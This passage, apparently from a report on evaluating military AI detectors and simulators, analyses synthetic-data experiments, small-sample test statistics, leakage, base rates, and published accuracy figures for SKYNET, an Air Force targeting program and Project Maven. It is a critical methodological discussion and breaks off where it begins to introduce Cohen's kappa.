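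A model trained on synthetic data can work on real data even when the real and synthetic points are far apart, as TNO's vehicle detector showed. A map might show simulated tanks at the top left, simulated lorries at the top right, real tanks at the bottom left and real lorries at the bottom right. The real and simulated images are far apart, but one vertical line separates tanks from lorries in both halves. A model that learned this line from simulated images would also classify the real ones correctly. It would fail if the real tanks and lorries overlapped, which a developer can see only by knowing which real images show tanks.

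A map on which real and synthetic images mix completely can mislead too, because the model may be ignoring the details that distinguish one howitzer from another. The maps also distort distances, since they reduce hundreds of dimensions or more to two, and a different setting can make a gap look wider or narrower. They are better for finding possible problems than for ruling them out.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

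A model's score on real data is much closer to what a user cares about. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025), from the French company Scalian and the French defence ministry, used such scores to compare two simulators of synthetic aperture radar (SAR). This radar combines echoes received along its flight path into a detailed picture. The "synthetic" in its name refers to the antenna, and its pictures can be real or simulated.

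One simulator searches a 3D model for the shapes that dominate a radar echo, such as plates and corners, and calculates their effects with formulas. The other follows rays as they bounce around the vehicle. The team gave both simulators the same 3D models and materials, trained classifiers on the simulated images using the same method, and tested them on real radar images of ten vehicle types.

Training on images from the shape-based simulator gave an accuracy of 80.58 percent, and training on images from the ray-based one gave 86.35 percent. Training on both together raised accuracy to 87.91 percent. People found it difficult to tell the simulated images from the real ones when the labels were removed, so inspection by eye would probably have missed the difference in accuracy of almost six percentage points between the two simulators. Even the model trained on both kinds of image mistook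 about a fifth of T-72 images for the similar T-62.

This score measures the simulator and the training method together. Better processing of the team's simulated images had already raised the shape-based result by about four points, nearly as much as the difference between the simulators. Camus and colleagues could draw a conclusion about the simulators because they kept everything else the same. Comparing two papers that used different 3D models and classifiers would not have supported that conclusion.

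The result also depends on how closely the test on real images resembles the intended use. Earlier researchers had reached almost 95 percent accuracy on another set of real radar images after training only on simulated ones. But its makers had worked hard to match their simulated vehicles to the real ones, and the images covered less than a quarter of the possible viewing directions. In a slightly less favourable test, accuracy fell to 66 percent. Camus and colleagues instead used generic 3D models from the internet, because an army rarely has exact details of an enemy vehicle.

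Developers can also tune a simulator, even unintentionally, until it does well on one test set. Camus and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the work with another radar and other vehicles, while hiding the test images from the people who made the synthetic data and trained the models. They report similar results. They also think real measurements are more useful for adjusting simulators and checking models than for training. That is debatable, given how much a few real photographs helped TNO's vehicle detector. A team with 30 real images has to divide them between training and testing.

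Some developers use synthetic data to test models. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) examined whether synthetic test sets rank 24 face-recognition models in the same order as real ones. Sets with an extremely high Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how much synthetic images differ from real ones, produced poor rankings. But among the better sets, two with higher FIDs gave more reliable rankings than one with a lower FID.

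Hofmeijer and colleagues see a more limited role for synthetic tests, as a way to find weaknesses. A developer can add fog to a simulated scene while keeping everything else the same, and learn whether the fog causes a detector to fail. This is very hard to do with real photographs. But the result applies to real fog only to the extent that the simulated fog behaves like it.

### The Thales experiment

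*Evaluating Synthetic Data’s Effectiveness* (2025), from the British branch of the defence company Thales, combines all these checks. The company wanted a model that could tell whether an acoustic image of the seabed, similar to a sonar picture, contained a certain object. It had 28 real images with the object, called positives, and more than 1,200 images in each of the other three classes: real images without the object, synthetic images with it and synthetic images without it. The synthetic images began as 3D renders, and a generative model then altered their style to resemble real acoustic images.

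Thales first compared the statistics of the synthetic and real images. One was the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency of the patterns in an image, weighted by their strength. It is higher for grainy images than for smooth ones. The synthetic images had much lower values than the real ones, both with and without the object. They were also more uniform on a measure that compares each pixel with others a fixed distance away. Possible causes were too little noise, too little background clutter, or repeated patches of texture, which this type of generator is known to produce. Thales did not reject the data because of these differences, since images with different statistics can still be good for training.

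Thales then set aside small test sets and trained a detector on each of six mixes of data. Only 11 real positives were available for training, so in three of the mixes it used flipped, rotated and slightly noisy copies to raise the number of positives to 1,251.

Thales scored each detector in two ways. The precision-recall area is closely related to average precision and runs from 0 to 1. It measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives and doesn't depend on a threshold, the score above which the model reports an object. The F2 score does depend on a threshold:

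F2 = 5*TP* / (5*TP* + *FP* + 4*FN*),

where *TP* is the number of correct findings, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses. A miss counts four times as much as a false alarm. Thales chose this weighting because a single missed object could be catastrophic in its application. The imaginary launcher detector from the first section, with its 90 correct findings, 198 false alarms and 10 misses, would have an F2 score of 0.65.

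| Training data | Area, real test | Area, synthetic test | F2, real test | F2, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic, 11 real positives, 1,251 real negatives | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic, 11 real positives, 12 real negatives | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Synthetic, copied real positives, real negatives | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
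| As above, with half the synthetic images | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Real only, with copied positives | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The model trained only on synthetic images was nearly perfect on synthetic tests, but its F2 score on real images was 0.17. If half the real test images contained the object, that score means the model found only about one object in six or seven. Yet it also had the highest area under the precision-recall curve on real images, 0.72.

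A model can rank cases well and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose it scores synthetic images at around 0.9 when they contain the object and around 0.1 when they don't. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. Real images differ from synthetic ones, so suppose the model scores three real objects at 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and three pieces of clutter at 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Every object still ranks above every piece of clutter, so the area under the curve is 1. But no image reaches 0.5, so the model detects nothing and its F2 score is zero. A threshold of 0.18 would separate the objects from the clutter, but a developer needs labelled real images to find that number.

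This probably explains much of the 0.17. For the four mixed training sets, Thales chose one threshold using real images and another using synthetic ones. The synthetic-only model had only synthetic validation images, so apparently nobody adjusted its threshold for real ones. A developer who saw only the F2 score might discard a model that mostly needed a new threshold, and one who saw only the area might deploy a model that misses most objects.

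The other results on real images are weaker than they look. The published figures imply that only 17 real positives and 17 real negatives were left for validation and testing combined, so a few images could change any of these scores. If half the real test images were positive, flagging every image would give an F2 score of 0.83, and only one of the six models scored higher, at 0.85. Under the same assumption, random ranking would give an area of about 0.5, and the model trained on real images alone had an area of 0.52.

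Thales proposes to judge synthetic data by the difference between a model's scores on real and synthetic data, which should be close to zero. The model trained on real data comes closest overall, with differences of 0.03 in area and 0.09 in F2. But a model that guesses at random would also have a difference of about zero, however bad the synthetic images were. The difference therefore means little unless the model also does well on real data.

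Thales also mapped the features of a model trained on real and synthetic images. The training images formed four separate groups: real images with and without the object, and synthetic images with and without it. Among images the model had not seen, the synthetic ones still separated by whether they contained the object, but the real ones did not. Thales concludes that the synthetic objects were too easy to tell from the background, so the model learned a simple boundary that does not work on messy real images. Larger and smaller networks gave comparable results.

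The shortage of real positives could be another cause. The model trained on real data alone also failed to separate unseen real images, and synthetic images can't explain that failure. Copies of 11 recordings add no information about how other recordings would look.

Thales, which sells defence systems, reports that the synthetic images fell short and attributes many of the faults to its choice of generator. The negative result is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest. But Thales has an interest in the assurance process it recommends, which is the part this experiment supports least.

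### Checking simulated behaviour

Battle simulators are harder to check because few real battles leave a complete record. TNO used a training exercise instead. Over 20 hours, soldiers cleared Marnehuizen, a village the Dutch army uses to practise urban combat, house by house. They fired lasers rather than bullets, and a system logged their positions, shots and hits. Heslinga and colleagues compared this log with their own village-clearing simulator.

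They made different versions of the simulator by changing how far soldiers can see, how fast they move and how often their shots hit. For each version, they measured how far the simulated soldiers' paths were from those in the log. Their measure pairs up points along two paths so that the total cost is as low as possible. In outline, the cost of each pair is

(1 − *α*) × distance between the points + *α* × difference in time.

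Only the route matters when *α* is 0, and only the timing matters when it is 1. A low total cost means the simulated movements closely match real ones.

The team then trained a simple model on battles from each version. It uses the number of houses already secured to predict how much longer the mission will take. They tested it on moments from the real exercise and measured its average error. If realistic paths reliably led to accurate predictions, developers could improve a simulator by comparing paths, without retraining the model after every change.

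The results support this, but only weakly. The rank correlation between the realism of the paths and the accuracy of the predictions was low but positive at every setting of *α*, and highest when the route counted for nearly everything. Heslinga and colleagues attribute the low correlation partly to random events, which can make two simulated battles with the same start unfold very differently. They don't yet know whether the correlation is strong enough to help developers. Their conclusion that the quality of a decision-support system is "directly related" to the simulator's fidelity is therefore too strong.

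The result is also limited because it rests on a single exercise. The log covers 96 participants, counting vehicles and opposing forces, which Heslinga and colleagues consider enough for a first exploration. It contains a lot of data on how soldiers move, but only one example of what the model predicts, which is how long a mission takes. A simulator could match that one duration by accident, for example if its soldiers walk too fast but shoot too badly. The team also looked for the best *α* using the same exercise, and says other missions may need a different value. The actual duration is unclear too, because the description of the exercise gives 20 hours, while the graphs of simulated mission times mark it as 9 hours.

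Soldiers in an exercise also know nobody will die, so they may cross a street they would avoid in a war. The opposing force was part of the exercise too. A close match with the log would therefore be good evidence of how Dutch soldiers behave in training, but much weaker evidence of how a real enemy would behave.

Brandt and Dasgupta (2023), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had an easier case. In *Synthetically Generating Human-like Data for Sequential Decision Making Tasks*, they used a few recordings of people playing maze games to generate more human-like play. They first measured how far the synthetic moves differed from the human ones, then used the synthetic moves in place of human play. The synthetic players completed the games every time.

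Brandt and Dasgupta consider the substitution the stronger test. It shows that the synthetic moves work, but a program can finish a maze without deciding as a person would. In the simplest game, only one route leads to the goal, so any successful player must take the same route as a human. Commanders in battle usually have more choices, so matching human decisions there would be much harder.

### Accrediting a simulator for one use

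Armed forces decide whether a simulator is good enough in three formal steps. Verification checks that the software does what its designers specified. Validation follows, and then accreditation, which officially certifies that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. Under the official American definitions in AcqNotes' *Verification Validation and Accreditation*, validation and accreditation also cover the simulator's data, so a well-tested program with outdated information about an enemy vehicle could still fail.

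The US Department of Defense, as it was then called, replaced its 2009 instruction on this procedure in September 2024 (DoD, 2024). Its more detailed manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoD, 2024), followed in December. The manual covers simulators used in operational and live-fire tests, where a simulated result may replace a real flight or shot.

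Under guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the agency running the test first states what it wants to use the simulator for and sets acceptability criteria. It then plans checks that fit this use, including any real-world test events they require. DOT&E must agree to the plan before the work begins. The agency must also make its own assessment rather than simply adopt someone else's.

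Suppose a navy wants to use a sonar simulator to train a detector for metal cylinders buried in sand. It might require that a detector trained on the simulated echoes find at least 85 percent of real cylinders in a sea trial, with no more than a set number of false alarms. If the simulator passes, the accreditation covers that use, but not cylinders in mud or a different sonar. The accreditation also doesn't allow the navy to replace the next sea trial with simulated echoes, because a simulator can be good enough to train a detector and still give a misleading estimate of how often the detector fails.

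Setting the criteria before the checks matters because a team that has already seen a result of 78 percent may find reasons to set the threshold at 75 percent. But setting criteria doesn't provide the evidence needed to apply them. To accredit the village simulator for predicting mission times, the Dutch army could easily choose an acceptable error, but it would need records of many more exercises to test whether the simulator stays within it. No such records exist for an enemy commander's decisions in a future war. An agency could still reasonably accredit a battle simulator for helping staff think of plans they had overlooked, but it would have little basis for accrediting it to predict which plan will win.

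## Testing a model on a small amount of real data

Suppose an army tests a detector on 21 real photographs of a new launcher, none of them used by the detector's developers, and it finds the launcher in every one. The detector could still miss more than one launcher in eight. Showing that a model is good takes many more real cases than exposing a bad one, which often takes only a few.

### What a run without errors proves

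Let *p* be the model's true error rate. The chance of getting one trial right is 1 − *p*, and if the trials are independent, the chance of getting *n* trials right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want the largest error rate that could still plausibly produce such a run, and they usually take "plausibly" to mean at least 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper limit:

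*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Trials, all without error | Error rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger tests, 3/*n* gives nearly the same answer. To support a limit ten times lower, testers need about ten times as many trials.

The limit means that a model with an error rate of 5 percent or more would have less than one chance in 20 of getting through 59 trials without a mistake. This is different from a 95 percent chance that a model with 59 clean trials has an error rate below 5 percent.

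Only images that contain the target help measure how often a detector misses it. If 30 of 59 test images show launchers and the detector finds all 30, testers can claim only that its miss rate is below 10 percent. The Thales seabed experiment had at most 17 real images of the object left for testing, so even a perfect score would have left a miss rate of 16 percent possible.

Requiring a test with no mistakes also rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent has a 45 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 59 trials. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one mistake, but they then need 93 trials to support a claim that the error rate is below 5 percent, and 473 for a claim that it is below 1 percent.

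When a model makes some errors, as most do, testers report a range for its true success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics paper, lists the 95 percent range for every possible result in ten trials. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate from 49 to 94 percent. Ten successes are compatible with a rate as low as 72 percent. This figure differs slightly from the one in the table above because the paper uses a two-sided range and an approximate formula.

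*RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robots, recommends at least 100 trials per task to compare two models. With ten trials, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50 percent, and 19 points when it is near 90 percent. With 100 trials, the margins shrink to about 10 and 6 points. A robotics team can easily run 100 trials in simulation, but an army may not have 100 real pictures of an enemy launcher to test a model on.

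### Weather, terrain and sensors

A single error rate for all conditions can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector finds every launcher in clear weather but only half of those in snow. If a tenth of the test pictures show snow, the overall miss rate is 5 percent, but the detector would miss half the launchers for a unit fighting in snow.

Probasco and colleagues want developers to test systems under different operational conditions and tell users where they work well and where they do not. This multiplies the number of real examples needed. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain and three sensors make 36 combinations. Testing each combination with 59 launchers takes 2,124 in total, and testing each with 299 takes 10,764. Even a model with a 1 percent error rate in every combination would have less than one chance in a billion of completing the smaller test without an error. Testers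 would therefore have to allow some errors, which would require still more launchers.

Testers can run fewer trials by assuming that some conditions are alike, for example that a detector which works in light rain also works under cloud. They can also use earlier results to choose the next trial. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) spreads 100 trials on a real robot over different camera views, table heights and object positions. In this kind of testing, a statistical model uses the results so far to predict how the robot would do in untried conditions. A rule then picks the next trial, for instance where the prediction is least certain.

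A military tester could do the same with distance, viewing angle and light. This reduces the testing needed only if performance changes gradually, so that a result at 40 degrees helps predict performance at 45 degrees. The method would not reveal a sudden failure in a condition the testers hadn't thought to include, such as a new kind of camouflage net.

### Near-duplicates and leaked test data

The formula for clean runs assumes that trials are independent, but pictures of the same vehicle are not independent trials. A drone filming a lorry at 30 frames per second produces 59 pictures in about two seconds. If the detector recognises the lorry in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in the other 58, so the clip counts for little more than one trial.

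Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

*n*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *N* is the number of pictures and *m* is the number of pictures per vehicle. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly results on the same vehicle are related, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If a test set has 300 pictures of ten launchers, 30 of each, and *ρ* is 0.5, the effective number is about 19. If the detector gets all 300 right, the test supports a miss rate below about 15 percent. Treating the pictures as independent would put that limit at 1 percent.

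Different vehicles can also share a source of error. Pictures from one exercise usually show the same few days of weather, the same landscape and the same crews with the same habits. An army could photograph 300 vehicles there and learn a lot about how its detector performs in that exercise, but it would still have only one example of an exercise, even if it photographed another 300 the same afternoon.

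Near-duplicates do more harm when they appear in both the training and test sets. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model or its developers before the test. If a developer shuffles the frames of a video and sets aside every fifth one for testing, almost every test frame will have a neighbour in the training data that shows the same lorry on the same road a fraction of a second earlier, so the model can score well by memorising the road. Developers can prevent this by splitting the data before they extract any frames and keeping all pictures of one vehicle, place or exercise in the same set.

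Synthetic data can also leak information from the test set into training. If a photograph used to adapt an image generator is also in the test set, a detector trained on the generated pictures has learned from that photograph indirectly, even though the photograph is not in the detector's own training data. The same problem arises if an artist builds a 3D model of a vehicle from photographs that testers later use.

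Developers also leak information when they repeatedly tune a system to the same test cases, which Camus and colleagues took care to prevent in their radar experiments. Choosing the best of several versions has the same effect. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a detector, each with a true error rate of 5 percent, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one version gets through 59 trials without a mistake is 39 percent. If the company reports only that version, its clean run looks like strong evidence but is mostly luck. A buyer can protect itself by withholding some real cases from the company and testing on them only once, but it is hard to spare any when there are only a few dozen.

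### When targets are rare

Precision, the share of a model's flags that are correct, depends on the base rate as well as the model's error rates, so an operator cannot work it out from the error rates alone, even if they are estimated accurately. The base rate was 1 percent in the invented launcher example in the first section, but real targets may be much rarer.

A detector that has a recall of 90 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless objects has a precision of about 99 percent on a test set with equal numbers of targets and harmless objects. If it searches 100,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, it finds 90 targets but also raises 999 false alarms, so its precision is about 8 percent.

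Precision can fall during a campaign even if the model does not change. If the enemy hides or loses half its launchers, the base rate halves and precision drops to about 4 percent. An operator who learned in the first week how often the flags were right would then overestimate that rate by a factor of nearly two.

A small test gives a poor estimate of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, when targets are rare. Suppose a launcher detector examines 299 harmless objects and raises no false alarms, which supports a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. If one object in 1,000 is a target and recall is 90 percent, precision could still be between 8 and 100 percent. To support a precision of at least 50 percent, testers would need about 3,300 harmless objects without a single false alarm. Harmless objects are easier to collect than launchers, but the test set needs to include some that resemble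 a launcher from above, such as fuel tankers and cranes.

### SKYNET

A US National Security Agency (NSA) program illustrates this arithmetic with only a handful of known cases. According to the agency's June 2012 slides, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the program aimed to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile-phone records. The agency scanned about 55 million phone identities in Pakistan for people who travelled and used their phones like known couriers. It had seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM-card identity.

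The analysts held out one example at a time, trained on the other six, and checked whether the model could find the one left out. They also took 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a target. Their first method, which measured how close a phone's behaviour was to the couriers' average, had to flag at least 20 percent of the random phones to find half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had to flag only 0.18 percent.

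The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent, again with half the couriers missed. These extra labels were weak because appearing in a report about couriers doesn't make someone a courier, and selecting numbers by their travel patterns builds the analysts' own idea of courier-like travel into the training data. Another measure, the average of 1 divided by each known courier's rank, worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

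A false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent on 55 million phones means about 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008 percent means about 4,400. The number of real couriers is unknown. If there were 1,000, the model would find 500 of them, and couriers' phones would make up 0.5 percent of those flagged at the higher false-alarm rate and about 10 percent at the lower one. If there were 100, they would make up about 1 percent at the lower rate.

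The test was also too small to estimate these figures precisely. If the model found four of seven couriers, its true recall could be anywhere from 25 to 84 percent. The false alarm rate of 0.008 percent represents eight of 100,000 phones. Sampling error alone makes that result compatible with between about 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms in the full population.

The slides also compare the model's ranking with phones that the agency had already chosen to monitor. Six of the 100 highest-ranked phones were among these, compared with an expected 0.13 in a random selection of 100. This is good evidence that the model did better than chance at finding people who interested the agency. But analysts' interest is not ground truth, and the comparison does not show what the other 94 were.

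One of the highest-ranked phones probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. A slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. His high rank is understandable because reporters who interview militants travel to the same places as couriers. It shows that the model had learned to detect a pattern of travel, but the reason for the travel could not be determined from phone records.

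Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were very few known cases to train and test on, and that using the same records for both, a form of leakage, would make the result worthless, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also suggests that the NSA had not tested the model on new data.

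According to the slides, the analysts left each of the seven couriers out of the training data when testing the model on that courier. They may not have done the same for the harmless phones. The slides list 100,000 random phones in both the training step and the test, without making clear whether they were different phones. If they were the same, the random forest could have memorised them as harmless, and the true false-alarm rate would be higher than the reported one. The seven couriers may also not be independent examples, since one person can use several SIM cards and couriers may travel together.

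It is unknown whether SKYNET contributed to any strike. The slides label the results preliminary, and an intelligence service can gain more by following a courier than by killing him. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes the program as generating intelligence for drone strikes, but also points to Guardian writer Martin Robbins's rebuttal of the press accounts. Nextgov considered the program's purpose unclear.

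Zaidan sued the US government, believing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to kill. In 2018 a judge dismissed his claim because he had not plausibly connected the program to such a list. Another journalist's claim in the same lawsuit, based on several bombings he had narrowly escaped in Syria, lasted longer. Ahl explains in *D.C. District Court Dismisses Journalist’s Drone Lawsuit* that a judge eventually dismissed it because the government invoked its privilege to protect state secrets.

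### A change of angle

Everything so far assumes that the real test cases resemble the cases the model will meet in use. In December 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program for which they did not. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile, seen at a slant by one sensor. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead.

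Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

The gap between 90 percent confidence and 25 percent accuracy is a failure of calibration. A model calculates its confidence from the same features it uses to recognise objects. If it has learned features that only work from one angle, it can misread an image taken from another and still report high confidence, because it was not trained to treat the new view as unfamiliar. An operator who used the confidence score to decide which findings to check would have checked the wrong ones.

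The Air Force changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles at the same time, so readers can't tell which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson also didn't say how many trials there were or what counted as "right". The case is a clear warning about this program, but it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy other programs would lose.

A small test can reveal a large drop in accuracy. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has less than a 0.2 percent chance of getting five or fewer of ten new pictures right. A model that is right 25 percent of the time gets five or fewer right in 98 percent of such tests. Ten labelled pictures from the new sensor would therefore almost certainly have exposed the problem, although ten correct answers would have proved little. For an army moving a detector to a new theatre, such a check takes little effort and is worth doing before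 anything else.

### Maven's measured accuracy

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. During one raid, however, an algorithm detected someone in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A tool with this record can still be useful, depending on how much time its false alarms take up.

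The algorithms improved in desert conditions and then did badly elsewhere. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told The Wire China that their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognise tanks, tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, or recognise objects in snow. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

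The Maven team responded by collecting satellite pictures of the Russian armoured column on the road to Kyiv and having the suppliers retrain their models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes suppliers retraining algorithms overnight. The scores began to recover, but gathering and labelling the pictures took time that an army may not have in the first days of a war.

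Such a recovery is also hard to measure. A single column contains many tanks, but they share a road, a season and a few paint schemes. If a team trains on some pictures of the column and tests on others, it will overestimate how well the model finds a tank hidden in a forest. A better test needs pictures from other places, but the team has few of those.

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. DailyAI's *Modern battlefields have become a breeding ground for experimental AI weaponry*, citing the Kyiv Independent, gives the same numbers but applies them only to recognising tanks, and attributes the drop to 30 percent to snow.

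The gap between 60 and 84 percent is probably not due to chance. Even if each figure came from only 100 pictures, the margins of error would be about 10 and 7 points. The figures are harder to interpret because "accuracy" could mean recall, precision or the share of pictures labeled correctly, and each would have different consequences for an operator. The published figures also include no human score for snow. Analysts may find tanks harder to see in snow too, so it is unclear how much of the drop was specific to the software.

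Maven's developers struggled from the start to compare the software with people. Manson says they had no baseline for human performance and thought the comparison unfair anyway, because software could search areas far too large for people and pass on what it found for someone to check. Their objection is reasonable if analysts would otherwise never look at those areas, but not if the software replaces analysts who would have looked. A fair test would have to measure both situations.

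Labels were another weak point. The project first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes wrote swear words on the pictures. It then tried several companies, with mixed success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Errors in test labels can distort a score in either direction. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will score only 90 percent, while a detector that has learned the labellers' mistakes may score higher than it should.

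Image models have improved since 2024, so these figures may be a poor guide to how Maven performs today. Newer public figures mostly measure use and speed. An intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* calls processing speed the best way to judge a year's progress and reports that delays fell by 80 percent in one year. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the geospatial agency has created formal criteria for accuracy and reliability and accredited two models. This is more relevant, but the article gives no scores.

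Manson describes less encouraging results from recent work at sea. Since 2023 the Maven team has collected a huge number of pictures of Chinese ships, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But she says accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be". On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking. Vasankari similarly attributes the failure of a model for sonar images to poor sensor data. More pictures of ships will not fix problems with the sensor, so a test should use the same camera and boat that the model will use in operation, preferably in bad weather.

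### Combining real and simulated trials

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but the simulator may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a few real trials to measure the simulator's error and correct the results of many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it, under the name SureSim, to robots that handle objects, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses it for a similar purpose.

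Testers first run some scenes both in reality and in the simulator. These are the paired trials. They then run many more scenes in the simulator only. The estimate of real performance is

*S* + (*R*ₚ − *S*ₚ),

where *S* is the average score in the simulator-only trials, and *R*ₚ and *S*ₚ are the average real and simulated scores in the paired ones. The part in brackets corrects for a simulator that is too easy or too hard. With *N* simulator-only trials and *n* pairs, the standard error of the estimate is

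√(var(simulated score) / *N* + var(real score − simulated score) / *n*).

The first term is close to zero when *N* is large. The second depends on how often simulated and real results differ for the same scene. Suppose a detector finds the target in 37 of 50 real trials. These trials alone give a success rate of 74 percent, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. The table shows what 1,000 simulated trials would add with each of two hypothetical simulators. In all but one of the cases where the results differ, the simulated trial succeeds and the real one fails.

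| | Rough simulator | Good simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated successes in the 50 pairs | 44 | 40 |
| Pairs in which the results disagree | 9 | 3 |
| Success rate in 1,000 simulated trials | 90% | 81% |
| Corrected estimate | 90 − 14 = 76% | 81 − 6 = 75% |
| Margin of error | 11 points | 7 points |

Both estimates are close to the real result, even though the rough simulator makes the detector look much better than it is. Combining the 50 real trials with the good simulator gives an estimate about as precise as 150 real trials would give alone. The rough simulator only raises the equivalent number of trials from 50 to about 58, which may not justify the effort of building it.

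A simulator whose results were unrelated to reality would add noise to every pair. If it reported success at random half the time, the margin would grow to about 19 points. Statisticians can limit the noise by giving the simulated scores less weight, down to zero if necessary. The method therefore doesn't require anyone to validate the simulator first. This is an advantage in military work because, according to research cited by Probasco and colleagues, few models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

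To make each pair, testers have to reproduce a real scene in the simulator, with the object in the same position and similar light. *Beyond Binary Success* does this with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a scene from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs. An army could photograph its own vehicles on a training ground and rebuild those scenes, but it could not easily reproduce an enemy commander's decisions. The method therefore suits object detectors much better than models that recommend courses of action.

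Prediction-powered inference also gives little help in proving that errors are very rare. Suppose the simulator and reality agree in all 21 pairs. The formula then gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty, which understates the real uncertainty. By the same calculation as for clean runs, the two could still disagree in 13 percent of scenes. A million simulated trials would not lower that figure, and testers who need to show a miss rate below 1 percent still need hundreds of real cases.

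Testers may also want to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. Ordinary formulas don't allow for this, because checking after every trial and stopping at a favourable result produces too many false positives. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with a method that allows such checks. In outline, the tester places imaginary bets against a claim such as "the average score is at most 70 percent". If the claim is true, the tester has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the tester can reject the claim if this happens. Chen and Weng demonstrate the method on invented data, not on physical robots.

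The most fragile assumption in *Beyond Binary Success* is that the testers draw all the scenes from the same range of conditions and then choose at random which ones to run in reality. The average error in the pairs describes the simulator's error in the other scenes only if both are true. A robotics laboratory can arrange this, but an army can usually run real trials only on its own ground, with its own vehicles or captured ones, in weather that allows flying.

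Suppose the 50 pairs in the table come from a summer exercise, while the 1,000 simulated scenes show a winter war. The rough simulator again gives a success rate of 90 percent, and the testers again subtract 14 points, so they report 76 percent with a margin of 11 points. But the simulated snow is too clean, and in winter the simulator overstates success by 50 points, so the true rate is 40 percent. More simulated winter scenes would not correct the error, but even ten real trials in snow would probably reveal it.

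## Expert panels, wargames and exercises as tests

Testers can count errors only when each case has a right answer. Plans and rankings seldom have one, so testers turn to experts. They can ask a panel to rate outputs without knowing where each one came from, or give experts and the model the same task and compare the results. They can also hold a live exercise in which the organisers place the targets and therefore know the right answers.

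Little of this work is public. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), a South Korean team, find in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy leaves few published evaluations of complete plan-generating systems. Most of the available evidence comes from press releases, interviews and a few small papers.

### Blind rating and agreement between judges

In a blind rating, testers collect plans from staff officers and from software, put them all in the same format, shuffle them and ask experts to judge each one. Hiding the source matters because a judge who distrusts software may mark its plans down. This is hard to do, since a machine's plan may be unusually tidy or lack an abbreviation that every officer uses. Testers can ask the judges afterwards to guess which plans came from the software, and if they guess well, the rating wasn't blind.

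The result measures how good a plan looks to people who know the subject. One judge may have odd tastes, so testers use several and check how far they agree. The usual measure for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

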